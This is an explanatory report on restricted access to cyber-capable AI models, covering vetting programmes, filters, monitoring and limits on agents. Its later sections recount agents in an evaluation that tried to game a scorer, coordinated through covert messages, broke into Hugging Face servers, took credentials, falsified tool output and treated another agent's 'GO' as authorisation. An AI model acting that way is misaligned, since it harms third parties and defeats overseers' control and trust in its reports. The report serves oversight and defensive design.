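A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic moved partway to a public release by launching Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). As with the later 5.2 versions, the two have identical weights. When a request to Fable touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, filters pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the rest Fable performed practically the same as Mythos.

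Under Glasswing alone, an accountant couldn't use the model because it was too good at breaking into computers. The pairing solves this, but the public version's safety depends on its filters. Outside testers in a contest that paid for results spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on almost any request. They found none, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

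Limiting release to a short list of partners can also fail to keep others out. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentions reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview. Choosing between the two forms partly means comparing the chance that someone defeats a filter with the chance that someone misuses a partner's access, and Anthropic has published far more about the filters.

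Mythos has more than one set of permissions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. Anthropic planned to give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters on, so a laboratory working on gene therapy wouldn't also receive a tool for breaking into networks.

Anthropic has since moved the line between the two products. With the 5.1 versions in September, it began letting Fable users look for software flaws, while requests to write exploits or run test attacks still went to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber filters intervene about 60% less per session for users of its coding agent. In the language of differential access, Anthropic now promotes finding flaws and manages exploiting them. This split helps defenders a good deal, since they need to know about a flaw to fix it. It protects everyone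 else only if exploiting a flaw remains hard for someone who already knows where it is, and an intruder could use another model to exploit the flaws Fable finds.

By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview in April. In seven months, access to this class of model had expanded from named partners to vetted applicants and, with filters, to the public, although a US government order interrupted access in June by suspending both products.

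The pairing also makes the public product harder for outsiders to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some of independent testers' questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding agent recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a careless tester could credit Fable with Opus's answer. Some testers held back their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their requests for 30 days. People who want to check a developer's claims about a restricted model may therefore need their own access programme.

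### Who decides, and who goes without

Anthropic alone decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public and chose which organisations could use it to protect themselves. Just Security objects that no regulator could have required this restraint, and that the next company might release a similar model at once or publish its weights. It calls for regulators to have the power to test a model and pause its release if the danger is too great.

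Shevlane anticipated the complaint about private power and replied that a developer can hand access decisions to somebody else, or a government can regulate them. This is correct in principle, and the US government has taken a growing part in these decisions. Anthropic consulted it about expanding access to Mythos 5 and set up the Mythos 5.1 biology programme in partnership with it. But a foreign hospital that wants the model now depends on two American decision-makers instead of one.

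A power to pause releases could stop a reckless developer, but it wouldn't help a company that a cautious developer had left off its list. That company would need published criteria, reasons for a refusal and someone outside the developer to hear an appeal. Anthropic has explained in general terms how it chose the second group of partners, but it didn't name the members of that group or the first 40 organisations beyond the launch partners, so outsiders can't check whether it applied its criteria evenly.

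The charge that Glasswing favoured the strong is easier to test. All the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most are very large companies. Choosing large suppliers makes sense because a flaw fixed in an Apple or Microsoft product also protects a user in Malawi. But those fixes don't protect the locally written software that a bank or ministry may run, so the case for large suppliers doesn't justify making everyone else wait.

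Mosk reports that firms in China and Russia, including Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky, could never get Mythos because of restrictions Anthropic had adopted before the model existed. Chinese firms still had Chinese models, but the US and British governments tested these and found them well behind Mythos. The exclusion keeps a powerful tool for attack away from companies that hostile governments might pressure. It also leaves flaws unfixed in equipment that people use far outside those two countries, and Mosk concludes that Glasswing opened a gap in software security between firms in different countries.

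The other group was independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. But they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code, so some of the firms that Anthropic left out got more attention from human experts.

No government agency is among the named launch partners, though UK AISI and CAISI both tested the model. In May Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to add partners, and the June group covered more than 15 countries. The expansion then stalled for a time. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to include international ones. Under any of these arrangements, a country without a large software supplier or close ties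 to the US government was unlikely to get early access.

Open-source projects were partly included from the start. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and sent the results to their maintainers. It also formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process the reports. But maintainers who receive only a report can't use the model to check whether a repair works. The funding was also lopsided. The $4 million in donations would come to $4,000 each if divided equally among 1,000 projects.

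For many maintainers, the larger problem was the volume of reports. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws by early June. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports before Glasswing began. Giving small projects access to the model would have been fairer, but without people to review and repair the code, it might have added to their backlog. Paid help with repairs would probably have helped them more.

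Some people suspect that restricting access to a model is a sales technique. On the day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He still thought the caution was warranted, because maintainers with nothing to sell were reporting a sudden improvement in AI-assisted findings. He also checked Anthropic's claim about a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and found the recent repair in the public code, surrounded by lines of about that age.

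Public evidence, including AISI's tests and Mosk's disclosure records, has since shown that the ability was real and that Mythos Preview was not mostly publicity. Anthropic also accepted filters on Fable that annoyed paying customers, which a company interested only in attention would probably not have done.

The timing of the public release is harder to defend. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had initially deemed the model too dangerous to release. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5. The final test results may have arrived during that week, and the system card reports a great deal of testing. But Anthropic hadn't said beforehand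 what results would be good enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met a standard or the company had become more willing to accept the risk. A developer that restricts a model could avoid this doubt by publishing the test the model must pass for general release on the same day it announces the restriction.

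## Vetting users and monitoring use

A developer that opens a model to vetted applicants has to decide whom to approve and then check what they do with it. Banks face a similar task and use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what the customer intends to do. Vetting reduces the number of people who could misuse a dangerous ability, and monitoring is meant to catch the ones who get through. Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy against misuse relies on both, along with security and safeguards in the model itself.

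### From application to withdrawal

The developer first has to define the permitted uses, because a reviewer can't judge an application without knowing what the applicant would be allowed to do. OpenAI limits its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, to defensive work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* doesn't allow anyone to use the models for extortion, mass destruction of data or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Whoever monitors the account can also check its activity against these definitions.

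To verify identity, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under an invented name and give investigators a person to look for after an attack. They can't establish what a person intends and may not establish nationality, which matters when a government restricts access by country.

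The developer then matches the level of access to the work. Anthropic advises organisations to reserve its highest tier for the few people whose work is still blocked at the tier below, and to give no access to employees who do no security work. If every employee of an approved firm had the highest tier, an intruder who stole any of their accounts would have it too.

Account security matters because a thief with an approved account bypasses the vetting. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that can't be copied to another device. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet the requirement. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, which software sends in place of a password, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most.

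The developer also has to record use, or it will have nothing to examine when it suspects an attack. By default, Anthropic keeps the requests and replies of Mythos users for 30 days. Finally, the developer has to review access and be able to revoke it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security, and they must then verify their identity again and reapply.

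*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post about Anthropic's restrictions, compares them with KYC checks in more detail. Banks learn each customer's normal activity so they can spot abnormal activity, and they examine higher-risk customers more closely. The comparison also helps show how monitoring AI use differs from monitoring bank accounts. A shopkeeper who suddenly moves millions through an account looks suspicious to a bank, but a penetration tester, whom clients pay to break into their systems, looks like an intruder on an ordinary working day. Whoever monitors the tester's account has to compare its activity with the work described in the tester's application, because comparing it with other customers' activity would flag almost everything.

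### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the pilot as based on identity and trust, since it's often unclear from a request alone whether the user is a defender. In April OpenAI added tiers for users willing to provide more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for those who develop exploits or run test attacks.

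OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how far the tiers differ. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with requests about advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for those with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

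Blue access therefore makes almost no difference to the most aggressive requests. It is meant for other work, such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins, which this test didn't measure. The test also didn't measure whether the person asking should have received an answer, and vetting for that matters more when a model complies more often.

On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. Daybreak Red customers need separate approval to use it. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, a Vanguard USA article that relays other outlets' reporting, lists further safeguards, including more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

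The table compares the cybersecurity tiers as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | Main security demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Physical security key for individuals; organisations follow a separate process |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisation-level review and set-up |
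| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber | Verified security set-up; requests only from approved internet addresses |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and others for incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws | A second login factor; API keys replaced weekly |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same models for authorised test attacks and exploit development | Phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, background checks |
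| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same models for authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | The Red Team demands plus single sign-on and malware protection |

Anthropic's tiers mostly change what a model will do, while OpenAI's also change which models a customer can use. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, but only for defensive tasks. A Blue user normally gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and has to switch to GPT-6 Sol or Luna for fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to change this.

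Specialized Access is also the only tier in the table whose published terms involve the US government in reviewing applications. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier jointly with the government and sets no target for how long that takes.

The companies also differ on data retention. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept it unless their organisation has an exemption. At OpenAI, Daybreak approval doesn't affect whether a customer has "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer doesn't store the customer's requests and replies. A customer with that arrangement must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

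Biology has separate programmes, and approval for Anthropic's cyber programme does not lift its biology safeguards. OpenAI reviews an applicant's biosafety measures, security controls and intended use, according to its *Life science research special access program*. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons.

Anthropic has been slower to open its models to biology than to cybersecurity. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Biologists and chemists outside the programme had to use Opus models for their professional work. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, as invite-only in September. By November,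 Anthropic was telling life scientists that they could apply, but its product page for Mythos 5.2 lists no entry conditions, so laboratories can't use it to judge their chances. Security teams can read exactly which certificates Anthropic will accept.

### A hospital and an independent researcher

Suppose a hospital's security team wants to use Mythos 5.2 to investigate computer break-ins and decide which software flaws to fix first. In Anthropic's programme, this work falls under Defense Access, which the company says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The team doesn't need approval to review code or repair known flaws, because the generally available models can do both.

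An administrator submits one application for the whole hospital, from the account where the team will work. It includes the registration details, a description of the team's work, and a statement that the hospital uses a second login factor and replaces its API keys every seven days. From 15 December 2026, logins will also have to be phishing-resistant, and long-lived keys will no longer be acceptable. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

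The hospital should consider its subscription plan before it applies, because on a Team plan, approval covers every user. Even a receptionist with an account would get the looser safeguards. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator can limit the looser safeguards to the security team.

If the hospital later wants its own staff to attack a copy of its network, it needs Red Team Access. It must prove that it has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised audit certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of the testers' skill. Because it operates critical infrastructure, it must include its listing in the sector's registry. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. The hospital can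 use Defense Access while it waits.

A small hospital probably has no such team and would hire a security firm. The firm must apply for access in its own name and get a second approval to work for clients. Its own staff must operate the model, and the hospital receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. This keeps the most permissive access with professional network testers, but a hospital that can't pay them gets no benefit. Critical-infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers can ask OpenAI for subsidised access through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

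Suppose an independent researcher earns her living from the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. She applies to Anthropic as an individual, with her passport, a selfie taken on her phone and a description of her work. She needs a paid plan, and on the Pro plan she has to buy usage credits to run Mythos. Anthropic counts her research as internal use, so she doesn't need the extra approval that client work requires.

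Defense Access lets her confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. These tasks may be hard to separate in practice, because exploiting a flaw is often the surest way to show that it is real. She could set up a company and apply again, but the company would need evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit for a published flaw. Without that, it would need at least a year of registration and two certified testers on staff, among other things. OpenAI similarly lets individuals apply only for Blue.

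Companies are easier to hold responsible than individuals, so it is fair to ask more of people who work alone. Barring them outright is harder to defend, because independent researchers do much of the work of finding flaws, and some have a longer public record than a newly approved firm. A developer could ask them for that record instead of a company registration.

### Monitoring the public version

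Most users never apply for special access, so the developer has to judge them by their requests. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, as Help Net Security reports. In February, OpenAI similarly began sending suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

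Falling back on a weaker model reduces the harm from classifier mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a programmer's harmless request, the programmer still gets help, though of lower quality. But switching models can spoil work that depends on consistent results. A scientist who runs the same analysis on 500 proteins might get some answers from Fable and others from Opus. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model produced each answer and when a fallback occurred.

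A developer can act against a single request or a whole account. OpenAI's early system acted partly on accounts, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, because joining the programme wouldn't suit everyone. Request-level checks do less damage when they are wrong, but they can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. Fable's safeguards therefore also check for patterns of misuse across several requests. Agents need even closer monitoring because they take actions as well as answer questions.

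### Why most blocks are wrong

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore stops 950 harmful requests but also blocks about 100,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

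The general formula is

share of blocks that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks. Here p is 0.00001, s is 0.95 and f is 0.001, which gives about 0.94%. Catching every harmful request would raise this only to about 1%. Halving the wrongly blocked share to 0.05% would nearly double it, to 1.9%.

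Adding a second check that looks only at what the first one flagged helps much more. If the second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 855 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones remain blocked, so about 46% of the blocks are correct. However, 95 harmful requests that the first check caught now get through, in addition to the 50 it missed.

These figures assume that the second check can catch the first check's errors. If both rely on the same words, such as "exploit" or "payload", the second will repeat many of those errors. If it kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, only about 4% of the remaining blocks would be correct. A second check is more useful if it uses information the first did not have, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's verified occupation.

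Anthropic has reported progress in reducing the number of requests its models block by mistake. In early testing across its chat app, coding agent and Cowork product, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. The drop was about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

That claim is plausible, because almost all blocks can be mistakes. In the invented example, the first filter could block 55% fewer requests and still stop all 950 harmful ones. But those 950 are such a small part of the total that the filter could also miss half of them and the drop would still be 55%. The figure is good evidence that users face fewer interruptions. To show that the filter is as safe as before, Anthropic would need to report how many known harmful requests each version catches.

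The same arithmetic is a reason not to suspend an account at the first flag. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests at random, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag. But ignoring the account's history helps attackers. If each harmful request has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who rewords a blocked request 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

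Repeated flags separate the two users better. Under the same assumptions, only about 0.4% of honest users would collect five or more flags in 1,000 requests, whereas the attacker would almost certainly collect five in 20. But real flags aren't random. A security engineer's ordinary work may trip the filter every day, so a count of flags will pick out professionals as well as criminals. It is better to use the count to start a review or invite the user to apply for vetted access than to close the account automatically.

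### How vetting fails

Physical security keys and short-lived API keys reduce the risk of stolen accounts, and restricting access to approved internet addresses limits where a stolen API key can be used. These measures don't help much if an intruder takes over a computer on which an approved user is already logged in. The developer then has to notice that the account is being used for different work.

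An insider is harder to stop because an approved employee has a genuine passport and a legitimate login, and may have passed a background check years before deciding to sell what the model finds. Anthropic limits the damage by capping the number of users in its two higher tiers and accepting only members of the team named in the application, but neither measure detects a team member who has decided to misuse the model. Requiring separate approval for each target helps more, because the employee then needs a colleague's agreement to attack a system.

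**Resale** gives unvetted people access to the model. OpenAI forbids its Daybreak customers from reselling access, passing on other people's requests or building the service into a product for outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a customer offers and doesn't yet accept products that let outsiders write their own requests to the model. These rules deter honest companies, but a dishonest one can relay strangers' requests through its approved account. Restricting the account to approved internet addresses won't expose this, because the relayed requests come from those addresses too, but a sudden change in the number or variety of targets might.

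Vetting also fails when it turns away legitimate users. In August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November, The Vanguard USA reported a complaint from some security researchers that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked.

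Some refusals come from the verification process itself. OpenAI admits that a technical error in its process caused some individual Blue users to lose access, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. When an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also means an honest applicant can't find out what to correct. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but a second attempt is more useful if they know what was missing from the first. A second reviewer could reconsider a refusal without revealing the checks to anyone outside the company. This would help small hospitals and lone researchers most, because they seldom have an account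 manager to call.

### Monitoring and customer privacy

A developer needs records of how customers use its model to investigate patterns of misuse, but customers have good reasons to object to those records. A hospital's security team might paste in a log that contains patients' names, or a bank might submit the source code of its payment system, and an intruder could steal the developer's stored copy.

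Anthropic chose monitoring when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. From 9 June 2026, it required data from these models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, probably including many with the most sensitive data. It changed nothing for consumers, because the company already kept their conversations for safety purposes.

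Anthropic has since tried to satisfy both sides. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system keeps requests and replies in the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported in September that some of the data would still be analysed where there was "substantial evidence" of misuse. In November, Help Net Security listed Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe among the customers testing the system. Later that month, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system was still not generally available at the beginning of December, but some customers had exemptions that let them keep zero data retention in the meantime.

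This arrangement reduces the data that leaves the customer's systems, but somebody still has to decide whether a flag is right. Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies can use Claude, doesn't yet support such review, so its customers can join the programme only if they have an exemption from data retention. Keeping the records on the customer's side also means that a customer who misuses the model controls the evidence, so the developer has to make sure that nobody can alter the records or turn off the monitoring.

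The accuracy of the filter determines how much private material reviewers see. In the invented example, staff who examined every flag from the first filter would read about 100,000 legitimate requests to find 950 harmful ones. If a second automated check screened those flags before staff saw them, they would read about 1,000 legitimate requests. A developer that improves its filters can therefore protect its customers' privacy without giving up human review.

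## Limiting what agents may do, in use and before release

Vetting establishes who gives an agent its instructions, but an agent can also take steps that nobody told it to take. OpenAI's own staff were running a legitimate test of cyber ability when their agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no identity check would have turned those staff away. Agents therefore also need limits on what they can reach, how long they may work and which steps they may take on their own.

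### What happened at Hugging Face

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. Each was supposed to work alone on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that each ask an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and return a string of text as proof. Some of the problems probably had no solution. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

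The agents were trying to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the problems. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

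Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

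METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate. But their account and OpenAI's agree on the main events.

### Six limits and what they cost

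Every limit on an agent makes it less useful. A firm that asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight would have to weigh six such limits.

Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task needs. It can read the old database but can't delete anything there, and it has no access to payroll or email. If it ruins the new database, the old records survive. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks agents to find their weaknesses, reports that the agents it could exploit often had tools that let them run arbitrary code. The drawback is that someone has to work out beforehand what the task needs, which is hardest for long tasks. If the agent discovers overnight that some records are in an archive it can't open, the job stops until someone can grant access.

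A network allowlist limits the agent to specified addresses. The database agent may need only two, but then it can't look up documentation or download missing software. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal service, and they used that service to reach the internet. A weakness in any allowed service can give an agent a way around the allowlist. After the break-in, OpenAI cut off all outbound access for these workloads, then began limiting it to a few approved destinations.

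Blocking access can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent reasoned at length about the problem and then tried to break into the package service. An agent with tight restrictions therefore needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

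Budgets cap an agent's time, computing or money. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far more computing for reasoning than its customers can use. But a cap can also stop legitimate work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened practice network cost $168, so a $100 cap would have stopped most of those runs, even if a security firm had wanted them to finish. A time cap also does little to prevent fast damage, since an agent can delete a table in its first minute. If the agent can buy things, a cap on purchases limits the loss directly.

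Human approval works best for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, paying an invoice or emailing customers. But waiting for approval removes much of the benefit of running an agent overnight. Approval also becomes worthless if the agent asks for it too often. JetStream, a security company, argues on its blog that somebody who rubber-stamps 400 agent actions a day is not a control. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have 72 seconds for each decision.

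A second model can screen more routine requests. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding agent, another model examines actions that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident. It would still have missed some, which is a reason to keep a person in charge of irreversible steps.

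The approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. An approval is safer if it unlocks the action in software the agent doesn't control than if it reaches the agent as a message it has to interpret.

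Monitoring has to cover whole sequences of actions. Creating a folder in a package store is unremarkable, but the agents used folder names to carry thousands of messages. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it is based on a test run after the breach, when OpenAI knew what to look for, and METR's investigation didn't cover it.

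An agent may also interfere with the record of its actions. METR found small-scale falsified tool output in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read. The firm should store its logs where the agent can't write to them. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, and it exposes customers' data to more people.

The last limit is a shutdown plan that states who may stop an agent and when. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even this may be slow, since the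 agents in July exchanged an average of close to 300 messages and files every half hour. OpenAI is working on systems that would end a run if nobody responds.

Faster shutdowns will interrupt more legitimate work, and a half-moved database may be worse than an untouched one, so the firm should design the job to stop at safe points. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disable 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. Someone also has to cancel the agent's credentials, because isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* attributes this warning about isolation to participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency.

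### How small risks add up over a long run

The figures in this example are invented. An agent takes 2,000 steps to move the customer records, and each step has a 0.01% chance of going outside the permitted scope, independently of the others. The chance that at least one step does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for each step and n is the number of steps. With p at 0.0001 and n at 2,000, P is about 18%. A step that is safe 99.99% of the time still gives nearly one run in five with a deviation.

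Now the firm has someone review the agent's work after every 200 steps. The chance of at least one deviation is still 18%, because each review examines steps the agent has already taken. But a deviation would last at most 200 steps before a person looks at it, and about 100 on average. Without reviews, it would last about 1,000 steps on average and could last the whole run. If the agent were sending ten customer records per step to the wrong place, reviews would cap the loss at about 2,000 records instead of 20,000.

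This assumes that the reviewer notices deviations. Only about 2% of the 200-step stretches contain a new deviation, so the reviewer will nearly always find nothing and may stop looking carefully. Each run also has ten six-minute reviews, which take an hour of staff time.

To reduce the 18% chance of a deviation, the firm has to shorten the run or make each step safer. Shortening the run to 1,000 steps would lower the chance to 9.5%. Cutting the risk per step to a tenth would lower the chance for the full run to 2%. Least privilege can help reduce the risk per step by making some out-of-scope steps impossible.

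The July incident gives three reasons to doubt that steps are independent. One is OpenAI's finding that the risk can grow as the agent keeps working. If the chance of a deviation starts at 0.01% per step and doubles every 500 steps, the full run has a 53% chance of a deviation, while a run half as long has a 14% chance. In that case, a time budget reduces the risk much more than it would under the simple formula.

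Risk can also be concentrated in a few tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. If one database job in ten is impossible and carries a 0.1% risk per step, and the other nine carry no risk, the average risk per step is still 0.01%, but 86% of the impossible jobs go wrong. The firm would then gain more by finding the impossible jobs in advance than by reviewing every job equally.

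Finally, agents can influence one another. If 1,000 agents did the job independently, about 180 would deviate, and the number would rarely be far from that. Agents that share what they find might produce no deviations for weeks and then hundreds within a day. At OpenAI, one agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and passed them to the rest. Some refused to take part, but a firm that runs many copies of the same agent shouldn't assume that they will fail independently.

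### Why the limits must begin before release

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can be riskier than use by customers. The company runs its newest models there, close to its credentials and model weights, and often with some safeguards turned off. Testers reasonably turn safeguards off to learn what the model can do without them. But such tests need stronger containment than ordinary use, and OpenAI's arrangement came closer to giving them weaker containment.

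OpenAI's customers get models with standing instructions, automatic review and classifiers, none of which were in place for the July tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own result, but if it is roughly right, customers' agents are much less likely to behave as the agents in the July tests did. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

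OpenAI also had about two months in which it could have acted. Agents in training began leaving notes for each other on 12 May. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents overloaded the package service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the message board was.

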